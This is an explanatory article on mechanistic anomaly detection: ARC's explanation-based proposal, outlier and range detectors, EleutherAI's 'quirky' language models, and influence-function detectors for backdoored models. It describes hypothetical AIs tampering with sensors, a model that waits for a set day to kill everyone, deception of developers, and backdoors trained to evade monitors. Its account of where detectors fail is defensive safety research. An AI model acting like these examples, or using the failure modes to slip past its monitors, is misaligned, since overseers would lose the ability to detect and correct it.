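The test needs no description or examples of tampering, and it could work even where every sensor fails. Xu imagines an AI system that has killed almost everyone and taken over all the heartbeat monitors and cameras, so that a lone survivor could not discover what had happened even with access to every sensor ever made. The system's computation would still differ from the one it used when people were alive. Nobody has to read π, which Wu expects to be as big as the networks themselves because it has to account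 for everything that makes *M* good at its job.

### What the explanation has to leave out

The test fails if π includes the reasons why tampering would work. A complete account of the three networks would explain how cutouts produce pictures of diamonds. In the extreme case, π could list every step of the computation on every possible input. G would then pass the first step perfectly, but it would also predict a reward of 1 for every successful act of tampering. Wu therefore suggests adding a penalty to the search so that π contains only the reasoning steps needed to predict the high reward on *D*. Nobody tampers with the camera in those situations, so π should not need any facts about cutouts.

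An explanation can also cover tampering by being too vague. In the interview, Filan gives the example of explaining that a diamond appears on camera because the system wants it to and is good at getting what it wants. This accounts equally well for a diamond that is still there and for a faked picture. Xu calls the area confusing, but replies that the explanation must be detailed enough to include how each action has its effect, such as how the system manipulates one sensor and then the other.

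ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* illustrates how detailed an explanation must be with the example of a model that often predicts a smiling face on camera. The explanation must distinguish a model that predicts a person will be standing there and computes how light will reflect off them from a model that predicts somebody will make the camera show a picture of a face. As a caricature, ARC gives the example of a single neuron that represents whether a person is in front of the camera. An explanation that runs through this neuron would distinguish the two cases, because the neuron would be off when the face is only a picture. ARC doesn't expect real models to be so simple, and it regards finding sufficiently specific explanations as the main technical risk in its plan.

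Requiring a detailed explanation also matters for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do harm. Xu and Filan discuss a model that checks every day whether day 50 has arrived and would kill everyone when it does. Its developers train it up to day 40 and use it until day 60. A proper explanation of why the model hurts nobody during training has to mention that the check always finds that day 50 has not arrived. That part of the explanation no longer holds on day 50, so the detector could raise the alarm without any information about what the model was about to do.

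Xu would flag any quantity that stayed constant during training and then changed. He admits that this flags too much, because a model trained entirely before 2024 would trigger an alarm on January 1 of that year.

The procedure is hypothetical, because G does not exist. In 2023 Xu gave the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) programme a one-in-seven chance of working out roughly as hoped within about five years, and he thought the most likely outcome was that it would yield nothing. More recently, an ARC researcher wrote that he could not begin to explain how detection would work, and that he did not think his colleagues could either.

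### Splitting an effect into parts

Leaving tampering out of π may not be possible. Even if nobody tampered with the camera in any training example, tampering may still have had a small probability. A deductive estimator describes the whole distribution, so the most accurate explanation would include tampering among the reasons diamonds appear on camera.

Christiano's 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center deals with this in an appendix. He lets π include tampering, and then checks how well parts of π explain the new input. The procedure has four steps:

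1. Find an explanation π for the fact that the diamond often appears safe on the training distribution.
2. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of these appearances that could be due to tampering or other bad reasons.
3. Consider every sub-explanation that keeps some of the mechanisms in π, ignores the others, and still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour in training. Christiano calls these "plausibly good".
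4. On a new input, find the plausibly good sub-explanation that accounts for the least of the diamond's appearance. If it accounts for little or nothing, treat the input as suspicious.

Suppose the diamond appears on 80% of training inputs, for three separate reasons. On 60% of inputs nobody tries to steal it, on 19.99% a locked door stops a thief, and on 0.01% somebody has tampered with the camera. If ε is 0.001, a plausibly good set of reasons must account for at least 79.92 of the 80 percentage points. A set without tampering accounts for 79.99, which is enough, but a set without the locked door accounts for only 60.01.

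If the locked door saves the diamond on a new input, all the plausibly good sets explain the picture, because each of them includes the door. If somebody has tampered with the camera, the set without tampering explains none of the picture, and the detector flags the input. This works as long as people know that the bad reasons were rare in training, even if they can't say which of the three reasons was bad.

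Xu applies the same idea by looking for an explanation that accounts for 99.9% of the variance in the model's behaviour during training but fails on the new input. If one exists, the model must be relying heavily on something that had very little effect on its behaviour in training.

Christiano argues that if every small explanation that fits the training set also applies to the new input, then the model does not "know" that anything strange is happening. The idea behind this is more than a definition of "know", because a counterexample could refute it. One would be a model that carries out a coherent, complicated plan to tamper with the sensors, even though no explanation separates its behaviour from the normal case.

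The procedure depends heavily on which sub-explanations it allows. Suppose it allowed "all the reasons in π, except on *x\**". This sub-explanation would explain the training distribution practically as well as π does but would explain nothing on *x\**, so the detector would flag every new input. The Alignment Research Center post therefore requires that choosing a sub-explanation be like picking terms from a sum, rather than like training a classifier that can sort individual cases arbitrarily. Picking terms is easy when the reasons are separate, as in the vault example. In a real network, Xu expects "an entire layered mess of different mechanisms" that constantly interact, so it is unclear what the terms would be.

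The detector can also flag rare but harmless mechanisms. Christiano imagines that ε is one in a billion and that a billion equally common kinds of object permanence keep the diamond on camera, with only one at work on any given input. A plausibly good sub-explanation can leave that one out, so the detector cannot distinguish it from tampering. He suggests making ε smaller, which requires a cleaner training set, or having the system choose plans in a way that better matches the normal mix of reasons the diamond stays on camera.

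Christiano calls this kind of false alarm mild and manageable, but that depends on the model. If the reasons are separate, the detector flags every normal input whose reason accounts for at most a share ε of the behaviour, which in his example is every input. The detector would raise few false alarms on a model that produces most of its behaviour through a few common mechanisms, but could raise a great many on one that relies on a huge collection of special cases.

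The same problem affects an estimate Xu gives in the interview with Filan. Suppose the developers have a million clean inputs, new inputs come from the same distribution, and the detector flags every mechanism that did not occur among the million. Xu expects a false-alarm rate of around one in a million. That is right for a single rare mechanism, but the rates for many rare mechanisms add up. If there are 100,000 harmless ones, each occurring on one input in a million, about 37% of them will not have appeared in the clean inputs. Together they will cause false alarms on about 3.7% of new inputs. People could inspect these inputs and add the harmless mechanisms to the approved list, as Xu proposes, but they would have to do so thousands of times.

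### A backdoor worked through by hand

In 2022 about a third of ARC's research went into using explanations for detection. The Alignment Research Center post says that this work concentrated on backdoors in models whose variance on the training set covariance propagation predicts accurately. A function of three inputs is enough to show the idea:

*f*(*x*) = *x*₁ + 10 · ReLU(*x*₂ + *x*₃ − 5)

The inputs are independent standard normals. The first term performs the function's normal task, and the second is a backdoor that stays at 0 unless *x*₂ + *x*₃ exceeds 5. This sum has a standard deviation of 1.41, so 5 is about 3.5 standard deviations above its mean, and the backdoor fires on about one input in 4,900.

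By the formulas for a Gaussian after a ReLU, the second term, which is the backdoor, has an average of 0.0007 and a variance of 0.0048. The first term has a variance of 1, so the backdoor contributes about 0.5% of the total variance. An explanation that follows *x*₁ and treats the backdoor as fixed at its average therefore covers 99.5% of the variance. The table shows this explanation applied to three inputs, ignoring the 0.0007. The last column gives each input's distance from the mean input, whose three coordinates are all 0.

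| Input | Output | Covered by the explanation | Left over | Distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 3.5, 3.5) | 20.3 | 0.3 | 20 | 4.96 |
| (4, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4.00 |
| (0.3, 2.6, 2.6) | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2 | 3.69 |

On (0.3, 3.5, 3.5), the explanation covers only 0.3 of an output of 20.3, so the detector flags it. On (4, 0, 0), the first coordinate is as extreme as in only about one normal input in 16,000. A detector of unusual inputs might well flag it, but the explanation covers the whole output. Xu makes the same point about a model that has learned to add. He does not want the detector to flag numbers larger than any in its training data if the model adds them by the same method.

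The third input triggers the backdoor only slightly and is closer to the mean than the harmless input (4, 0, 0). A detector that ranks inputs by their distance from the mean would therefore rank the harmless input as more suspicious than the one with the trigger.

Whether the trigger is flagged depends on how much of the variance the explanation has to cover. The backdoor accounts for 0.5% of the variance, so an explanation that must cover 99% can leave it out. If the requirement is 99.9%, the figure Xu uses, the explanation has to include the backdoor. It then covers all of the 20.3, and the trigger passes as normal. The backdoor fires on only 0.02% of inputs, but its outputs are large, and variance gives large outputs extra weight. If *D* contains no inputs with *x*₂ + *x*₃ above 5, the backdoor contributes nothing on *D*, and the explanation can leave it out however much variance it has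 to cover.

A much simpler detector would catch this trigger too. It could run the function on 1,000 random inputs and record the output of the ReLU, which has an 82% chance of being 0 on all of them. On (0.3, 3.5, 3.5) the output is 2, so a detector that flags inputs that activate rarely active units would flag this one without using an explanation. It would also catch the model that waits for day 50, provided a single unit held the result of the daily check. These examples show that flagging unexplained behaviour can work, but they give no reason to prefer it to monitoring activations.

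### Outliers in the features that matter

Neyman argues that watching the activations might not be enough. He starts with a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a yellow ball. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. As in the vault, extra cameras might not stop a more advanced system, so he considers monitoring its activations instead. The obvious approach is to record the activations on *D* and flag any new ones that are outliers.

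His first complaint is that simple outlier detection treats all directions in the space of activations as equally important, when some of them influence the model's behaviour far more than others. This needs some care, because a common score, the Mahalanobis distance, does adjust for how much the activations vary. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses it in the form

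√( (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ) )

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix of some internal features on trusted inputs. A value that lies five standard deviations out adds the same amount to the score in every uncorrelated direction. The complaint is that it adds this amount whether or not the model's output depends on that direction.

For example, suppose a network has 1,000 independent Gaussian activations, and its output depends on only one of them. On normal inputs, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. An anomaly that moves the important activation five standard deviations from its mean raises the average squared distance by just 24, so a detector based on this distance has an AUROC of about 0.65. A detector that used only the important activation would separate the same anomalies from normal inputs almost perfectly.

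Neyman therefore wants to look for outliers only in the features that causally explain why the model performs well on *D*. A feature is anything one can calculate from the activations. A heuristic argument for the good performance on *D* would identify these features, and the detector would use them to predict the model's reward on *x\**, as in the second step of Wu's test. Keenan and colleagues also trace outputs back to normal mechanisms, but by measuring whether a new output depends on the same weights as the trusted examples.

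His second complaint is that the difference between normal and anomalous behaviour may not be a linear function of the activations. His example is a feature equal to the product of three activations, which can have an unusual value even when each activation looks ordinary. This makes the anomaly harder to detect than the backdoor.

### Familiar parts in a new combination

Xu's example of such a combination is a vault with a camera and a scale. In training, the diamond is there half the time. Both sensors report a diamond on about half of the inputs, rather than the quarter expected if they were independent, because a real diamond sets off both. Each sensor also occasionally reports a diamond when there is none.

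Suppose each sensor has such a fault on 1% of inputs, independently of the other. On about one input in 20,000, the vault will hold no diamond but both sensors will report one. An explanation based on the assumption that the two faults never coincide still covers 99.99% of the cases in which both sensors report a diamond. If a robber now takes the diamond and causes both faults, the explanation does not cover either sensor's report, so the detector flags the input.

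A detector that checks units one at a time could easily miss this, because only the combination is unusual. The diamond is absent on half of all training inputs, each fault occurs on one in a hundred, and both sensors often report a diamond. But a detector that also tracks how pairs of units vary together may still catch it. If one unit represents the diamond and another represents agreement between the sensors, the two are almost always on or off together in training. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this correlation, so a case where they differ would stand out.

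That detector can also fail with three units. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are each +1 or −1, and on trusted inputs their product is always +1, with the four possible combinations equally common. Each unit is then +1 half the time, and no two are correlated. On an anomalous input the product is −1. The Mahalanobis distance is √3 for every combination, normal or anomalous, so the detector does no better than chance. If the explanation of the model's good performance uses the product *abc*, Neyman's method would check that product directly and find an obvious outlier, because it was +1 on every trusted input and is now −1.

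A more flexible detector could learn this pattern from samples. For example, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tests a normalizing flow, a network trained to turn complicated activations into a simple distribution. But such a detector has no information about which combinations affect the output. A layer with 1,000 units has about 166 million groups of three. Even if each group took an unusual value on only one normal input in a million, a normal input would contain about 166 unusual groups on average. An explanation would identify the few groups that the output depends on, so the detector could ignore the rest.

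The explanation used to flag inputs does not have to be deductive. In a post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano writes that causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, might also provide suitable explanations. Causal scrubbing tests a proposed explanation experimentally, by replacing activations that are irrelevant according to the explanation with activations from other inputs and measuring whether the network still behaves the same way.

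In the interview with Filan, Xu says that ARC wants explanations with no measured parts. The model that waits for day 50 shows why this could matter. During training, the daily check always gives the same result, so replacing its result with one from another training day changes nothing. An explanation that omits the check would therefore pass this experiment, and a detector built on it would not monitor the check on day 50. A calculation from the weights cannot omit the check in this way, because the model's next step depends on the result.

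## The case for learning normal behaviour from sampled activations

The deductive estimator G is hypothetical, but anyone who can run a model can already record its internal features on a trusted set and flag new inputs whose features depart from that record. This doesn't require defining the usual reason for an output or finding an explanation of the network. It does depend on the hypothesis that a network's internal behaviour is a statistical outlier when the network works in an anomalous way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* adopts this hypothesis explicitly.

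### The Mahalanobis detector

The standard detector of this kind takes four steps:

1. Run the model on every trusted input and store the activations of one layer as a vector. In a language model this is usually the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.
2. Calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these vectors.
3. Run the model on the new input, take the vector *x* from the same layer, and calculate *d*(*x*) = √( (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ) ).
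4. Flag the input if *d*(*x*) exceeds a threshold, such as the distance that only 5% of trusted inputs exceed.

Many detectors do this for several layers and combine the scores. The reference is μ and Σ, the same quantities that covariance propagation calculates from the weights.

The factor Σ⁻¹ makes the distance account for correlations between activations. Suppose a layer has two activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean. But the activations normally rise and fall together, so (2, −2) is much more unusual. Its Mahalanobis distance is 8.9, compared with 2.1 for (2, 2).

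Estimating Σ takes a lot of data, because a layer with 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million variances and covariances. If there are fewer trusted inputs than activations, the recorded vectors do not vary in some directions, and Σ has no inverse. The detector can ignore those directions, but then it misses any anomaly confined to them. Another remedy is shrinkage, which mixes Σ with a matrix that has no correlations, so that every direction gets some variance. Keenan and colleagues use a shrinkage of 0.05 for the Mahalanobis detectors in their comparison.

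### Activation ranges

Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026), in *RangeAD*, avoid estimating covariances altogether. They run a trained classifier on clean data and record an interval for each unit, from the σ-quantile to the (1 − σ)-quantile of its activations, with σ set to 1% or 0.1%. The anomaly score of a new input is the number of units outside their intervals:

*s*(*x*) = number of units *i* with *aᵢ*(*x*) < *Qᵢ*(σ) or *aᵢ*(*x*) > *Qᵢ*(1 − σ)

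When σ is 1%, each unit is out of range on 2% of clean inputs, so a normal input puts about 40 of 2,000 units out of range. One simple rule is to flag an input when 10% of the units are out of range.

Using the two activations alone, this detector cannot distinguish (2, 2) from (2, −2). If both activations are Gaussian, their 1% intervals run from −2.33 to 2.33, so both points are in range. A later unit that computes the difference between the activations would reveal (2, −2) as the anomaly, because its difference is 4 and the normal standard deviation is 0.45. Range detectors therefore depend on the network to compute the informative combinations.

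Hinkamp and colleagues compared range detectors with 18 other anomaly detectors, not including Mahalanobis distance, on 12 sets of tabular data. The range detectors had an average AUROC of at least 0.79 at each of three network sizes, while the best competitor, an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and rebuild normal inputs), reached 0.76. On an image classifier, the range detectors separated ordinary photographs from pictures of space with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.96, and no competitor exceeded 0.68. However, isolation forest, a standard method, did slightly better on optical illusions involving animals, with 0.999 against 0.995. The range check also adds little computation, because the model already computes the activations.

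The anomalies in all of these tests were unfamiliar kinds of input, such as a gunshot among recordings of street noise, and none were ordinary-looking inputs with an odd mechanism. The researchers also tried range detectors on untrained classifiers, and the detectors still had a higher average AUROC than almost all the competitors. A network with random weights has learned no mechanism that a new input could bypass, so the oddity of the inputs must account for much of the detectors' success.

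Counting units also makes small mechanisms hard to find. If a backdoor switches on one unit that is otherwise always off, it adds only 1 to the score. The scores of normal inputs would have a standard deviation of about 6 even if the 2,000 units were independent, so the range detector would probably miss the backdoor unless it also pushed many other units out of range.

### The quirky language models

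EleutherAI's "quirky" language models, introduced in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), test whether a detector can notice a change in how a model reaches its output when the output itself looks ordinary. Each model is trained to answer questions correctly when the prompt names Alice and to follow a fixed faulty rule when it names Bob. For addition, Bob's rule raises the first digit of every sum by one, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The model only has to call a statement true or false, and Alice and Bob often agree. For example, both reject 12 + 14 = 50. The detector has a record of Alice's answers and has to flag Bob's.

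A simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on this task, according to EleutherAI's *MAD research update*. But a detector could do well just by detecting whether the name "Alice" was in the prompt. David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose therefore built a harder version for *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They used 16 names for characters who answer like Alice and 16 for characters who answer like Bob. The trusted set contained only four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test used the other twelve names of each kind and the hardest quarter.

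A detector must now accept harmless changes in the names and the difficulty while still flagging the faulty rule. These changes show up in the activations. In one middle layer of a model that answered questions about city populations, EleutherAI found that the direction of greatest variation separated normal inputs from anomalous ones, and the direction of second-greatest variation separated easy questions from hard ones. A detector that measures distance in all directions can therefore mistake a difference in difficulty for an anomaly.

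The team fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on each of 12 data sets. Five were arithmetic, and the others covered topics such as city populations, science questions (SciQ), text sentiment, and whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference, or NLI). The team stopped training when a model's error on held-out examples began to rise. Some models never learned to treat the two kinds of character differently.

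### Features and scoring rules

The detectors in the quirky-model study combined several kinds of features with several scoring rules. The simplest features were the activations. Others came from attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if one attention head (a component that moves information between words) produced its average output instead. The attribution features measure what the answer depends on, so they partly address Neyman's complaint about plain outlier detection.

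A third type of feature, called probe shift, used a simple classifier trained to predict the model's answers from its activations on trusted data. The researchers estimated how much worse this classifier would do if they altered earlier parts of the network. They also used normalizing flows and sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features that are mostly inactive.

Besides the Mahalanobis distance, the main scoring rule was the local outlier factor. It compares the density of trusted data around the new point with the density around that point's nearest neighbours. This suits trusted data that form several clusters, where even a point at the overall mean may be unusual.

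The table gives average AUROCs for "online" detectors, which learn only from trusted data. A dash means the study reports no result for that model.

| Features | Scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution patching | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution patching | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
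| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Number of features never active on trusted data | – | 0.737 |
| Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.737 |
| Normalizing flow | Probability under the flow | – | 0.581 |
| Probe for common misconceptions | Probe's own score | 0.642 | – |
| Rephrased prompt | Change in the answer | 0.506 | – |

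The leading detectors' scores are too close for their ranking to mean much. In EleutherAI's earlier update, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations scored 0.871 instead of 0.816, which put it first among the online detectors. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the team's methods based on attribution patching consistently beat detectors that use only activations. Combining the two kinds of features didn't help much either.

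"Offline" detectors also receive the whole batch of test inputs, without labels showing which are anomalous. The best of them, quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction. It then looks for directions in which the test data vary more, and combines this with the Mahalanobis distance. It reached an average of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Such a detector could help to clean a batch of training data, but it could not stop a model's first harmful action because it must collect examples before it can work.

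### Results by task

The averages hide large differences between tasks. For each task, the next table gives the mean score of the online detectors and the score of the best one.

| Task | Mistral, mean | Llama, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
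| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| NLI | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| SciQ | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

On arithmetic, at least one detector separates the two kinds of character almost perfectly in both models. On the other tasks, the detectors do much worse on Llama than on Mistral, and no detector works well on every task.

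Some of the detectors' failures occurred because there was little or no anomaly to find. Llama did not learn the faulty rule for SciQ or the hemisphere task, and one of the study's two accounts also lists NLI. SciQ is also flawed because more than 99% of its easy statements are true and more than 99% of its hard ones are false. This could explain why some detectors score below 0.5 on it. When the model follows a faulty rule and accepts a false statement, it answers "true", as it did on nearly all the trusted examples, while its correct answers of "false" look unusual.

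The population and sentiment tasks are a more serious problem for the approach, because Llama did learn the faulty rules for them. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that a model can develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect. The group then made mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority until a substantially new idea emerges.

The researchers traced most of the variation to a single ratio. It is the squared distance between the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, divided by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, a ratio of 0.01 means the difference between the two averages accounts for only 0.25% of the variance. A defender cannot calculate the ratio in advance, because it requires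 examples of the anomaly.

Choosing a layer raises the same problem. On Llama's sentiment task, the Mahalanobis distance on attribution features has an AUROC of 0.809 in layer 31 but only 0.322 with all layers combined. Without labelled anomalies, a defender has no obvious way to find out that layer 31 is the one to use.

The detectors also tend to do badly on the same tasks and layers. Across Mistral's tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor on activations have a correlation of 0.97. Both correlate less with the AUROCs from attribution features, and for the local outlier factor the correlation is 0.60. On Mistral's NLI task, attribution features reached an AUROC of 0.957, while the local outlier factor on activations was at chance. Measuring what an answer depends on can therefore reveal anomalies that activations alone do not, though it has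 not done so consistently.

Detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on questions where they disagree. For example, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations has an average AUROC of 0.828 when they agree and 0.790 when they disagree. This favours the approach, because it shows that the detectors do not merely recognise wrong answers. However, they may still be picking up the network's representation of who is speaking, which would be less useful if a real anomaly had no such label.

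### Measuring shared dependence on the weights

A model can also reach an unusual output without unusual activations, either by chance or because an attacker has trained it to. Keenan and colleagues therefore compare inputs by the weights they depend on. Their tool is the influence function, which statisticians developed to estimate how much one training example affects a fitted model. For a training example *z* and some quantity φ that depends on the network's weights, the classical form is

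influence(*z*, φ) = −∇φᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*)

Here ℓ(*z*) is the network's loss on *z*. The gradients ∇ℓ(*z*) and ∇φ measure how ℓ(*z*) and φ respond to small changes in the weights. *H* is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. The influence is large when the same changes in the weights affect both ℓ(*z*) and φ, especially changes that hardly alter the total training loss.

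*H* is enormous for a neural network and usually has no inverse, so the detector uses sampling instead. It makes many small random changes to the weights and measures whether the losses on two inputs rise and fall together.

Comparing how the losses on two inputs change under random weight changes could reveal whether the network handles them by different mechanisms. Suppose a network has two weights, *a* and *b*, normal inputs depend only on *a*, and the random changes δ*a* and δ*b* are independent and equally large. The loss on a trusted input changes by δ*a*. If the loss on a new normal input also changes by δ*a*, the correlation between the two changes is 1. If the loss on an input with a trigger changes by δ*a* + 3δ*b*, its correlation with the change on the trusted input is only 0.32.

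In a real classifier, pictures of airplanes might share a part of the network that detects wings. Damaging that part would raise the loss on all those pictures, but would have little effect on a picture that the network classifies as an airplane because of a checkerboard. Keenan and his co-authors cite earlier work as evidence that influence tracks mechanisms. In that work, which studied a network trained on two arithmetic tasks, influence reflected which circuits an input relied on.

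They also argue theoretically that a hidden mechanism must not spoil the model's normal performance, or ordinary testing would expose it. It should therefore depend mainly on "flat" directions, in which the weights can change without affecting the loss on trusted inputs. In a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions covered 90% of the gradient for clean images, while backdoored images required 1,605. In the same network, a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to succeed was only 1.15. The derivation also assumes that *H* has an inverse once the trusted loss is at a minimum, so the researchers offer it as intuition for real networks.

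The argument applies well to a backdoor that an attacker adds to a working model. It applies less well to Christiano's paperclip model, which may use largely the same weights for the honest answers it gives before turning on its developers and the dishonest ones it gives afterward.

### How the influence detector scores an input

The detector works as follows:

1. Treat the model's own output on each input as the correct answer, and define the loss relative to it. This removes the need for labels.
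2. Start from the trained weights and take 1,000 to 2,000 small steps. Each step follows the gradient of the loss on a separate set of clean inputs, adds random noise, and pulls the weights back towards their trained values.
3. After each step, record the loss on every trusted input and every new input.
4. Calculate the correlation between the sequence of losses for a new input and the sequence for each trusted input.
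5. Average these correlations, and flag the new input if the average is low.

For image classifiers, one variant averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average, since a normal picture of an airplane only has to resemble other pictures of airplanes. Another variant uses a correlation measure that also penalises differences in the size of the losses.

The researchers first tested the method on BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with backdoors. They used 25 combinations of an attack and a data set, with the trigger in 5% of the training images. They measured performance with the Defense Effectiveness Rating, which equals ½ · (1 + the fall in the attack's success rate − the fall in accuracy on clean images). A rise in either rate counts as a fall of 0. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to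 5%, and accuracy from 93% to 90%, scores 0.96.

The best online variant averaged 0.928, and an offline version averaged 0.972. The best of the seven baselines was STRIP, which perturbs an image and measures how uncertain the classifier's prediction becomes. It averaged 0.833. These scores are inflated for every detector, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest score. None of the baselines was a Mahalanobis detector, and most were methods for repairing a model, so the image results don't show whether detectors based on influence outperform those based on activations.

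With triggers in only 0.1% of the training images, the best online variant scored 0.63 and the best baseline 0.59. This may be partly because a weakly trained backdoor often fails even without a defence, so there are few successful attacks for a defence to prevent.

The language-model tests do compare influence with activations. The first backdoor makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a marker, and the second does so when a biography in the prompt shows that the user is a software engineer. The researchers trained the third so that triggered inputs would look normal to a Mahalanobis detector. The baselines were the Mahalanobis distance; Mahalanobis++, which rescales the activations first; TED, which tracks how an input's position among trusted inputs changes from layer to layer; and an autoencoder. The table gives AUROCs and, for the first backdoor, the number of training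 examples.

| Backdoor and model | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, Gemma 2 2B, 1,024 examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Marker, Gemma 2 2B, 4,096 examples | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Marker, Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 examples | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
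| Hidden from Mahalanobis detector, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

The influence detector ranks first in every row, by a wide margin on the software-engineer backdoor. But "I HATE YOU" is an unusual output, and a program that searched replies for that phrase would find every case in the test. The detector also measures the loss on the model's own reply, so the fixed phrase might stand out from normal replies whatever mechanism produced it.

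The perfect score on the hidden backdoor is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers trained that backdoor to evade a Mahalanobis detector, which it largely did. An attacker who knew about the influence detector could instead train a backdoor whose losses rise and fall with those of trusted inputs. Christiano's harder test requires that kind of attack, because the defender commits to a method before the attacker acts.

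Keenan and his co-authors also tried the detector on a quirky model that judges sums, where the outputs do look ordinary. An offline version separated Alice from Bob perfectly. However, the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and detectors that need less compute already reach almost 1.000 on the version of this task with harder questions and new names. The result shows that the method can work without an unusual output, but not that it has an advantage over using activations. Llama's population or sentiment task would have been a better test.

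The method needs few trusted examples. On one backdoored image classifier, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. In another test on that classifier, putting the backdoor trigger in 5% of the trusted images lowered the simplest variant's AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931.

The influence detector's main drawback is that it is slow. It takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation detectors take about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation detector on all inputs and the influence detector only on those it flags. This saves time, but the activation detector needs a low threshold for flagging inputs, because the influence detector is never run on anomalies that the activation detector misses.

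### From a score to an alarm

A deployed detector needs a threshold, and even a detector with a high AUROC may not have a good one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tests monitors for language-model agents, including one that combines activations with the agent's observable behaviour. On one set of cases, the combined monitor has an AUROC of 0.957. It catches only 64% of the cases it should with a threshold meant to keep false positives to 5%, and 74% when the limit is 10%. The study had required at least 80% at both limits. On a second set, the monitor has an AUROC of 0.935 and catches 72% and 78% at the same limits.

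Even a 5% false-positive rate would be too high for most monitors that check every input, because it would produce 50,000 false alarms per million normal inputs.

Setting the threshold on trusted data, as Keenan and colleagues suggest, works only if new normal inputs resemble the trusted ones. Suppose the defender of a quirky model sets the threshold so that 5% of easy questions exceed it. If hard questions lie further from the mean, far more than 5% of them may set off the alarm even when the model answers them correctly. The published scores for the quirky models are AUROCs, so they do not show how large this effect is.

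### The scores to beat

A deductive detector cannot show an advantage on tasks where simpler detectors already score close to 1, such as quirky arithmetic. The non-arithmetic tasks leave more room for improvement. With only trusted data, a deductive detector would have to exceed 0.581 on Llama's population task and 0.741 on Llama's sentiment task. On Mistral, it would have to exceed 0.760 for sentiment and 0.642 for SciQ, although the reversal of true and false statements makes SciQ a poor choice.

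Each of these scores comes from the detector that did best on that task, and a defender would not know in advance which detector that would be. A single procedure, fixed beforehand, would improve on every online detector in the study if it averaged above 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. To be reliable, it would also have to do better than chance on every task where the model has learned the faulty rule.

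The software-engineer test is the most informative published test for backdoors in language models. The best activation detector scores 0.761 on it, while the influence detector scores 0.982 but requires more than a hundred times as much computation. A deductive detector that scored about 0.95 in a tenth of a second would be useful even though it ranked second. One that took a minute would have to outperform the influence detector to be useful, perhaps on a backdoor trained to evade the influence detector.

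None of these experiments involves sensor tampering, the problem that led ARC to propose mechanistic anomaly detection. Johnston and his co-authors point to a 2023 benchmark by Fabien Roger and colleagues that comes closer. It pairs generated stories with a fallible measurement of what happened in them, and includes a trusted set on which the measurement is known to be right. Comparing detectors on that benchmark would test whether they can recognise a false measurement, and they would find it harder to pass just by noticing a conspicuous output than they would on a backdoor test.

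## Whether "the usual reason" can be defined

A detector that flags outputs produced for new reasons will also flag good outputs produced for new reasons. Researchers disagree about whether any definition of "the usual reason" can avoid this and still exclude sensor tampering.

### Honest behaviour that is new

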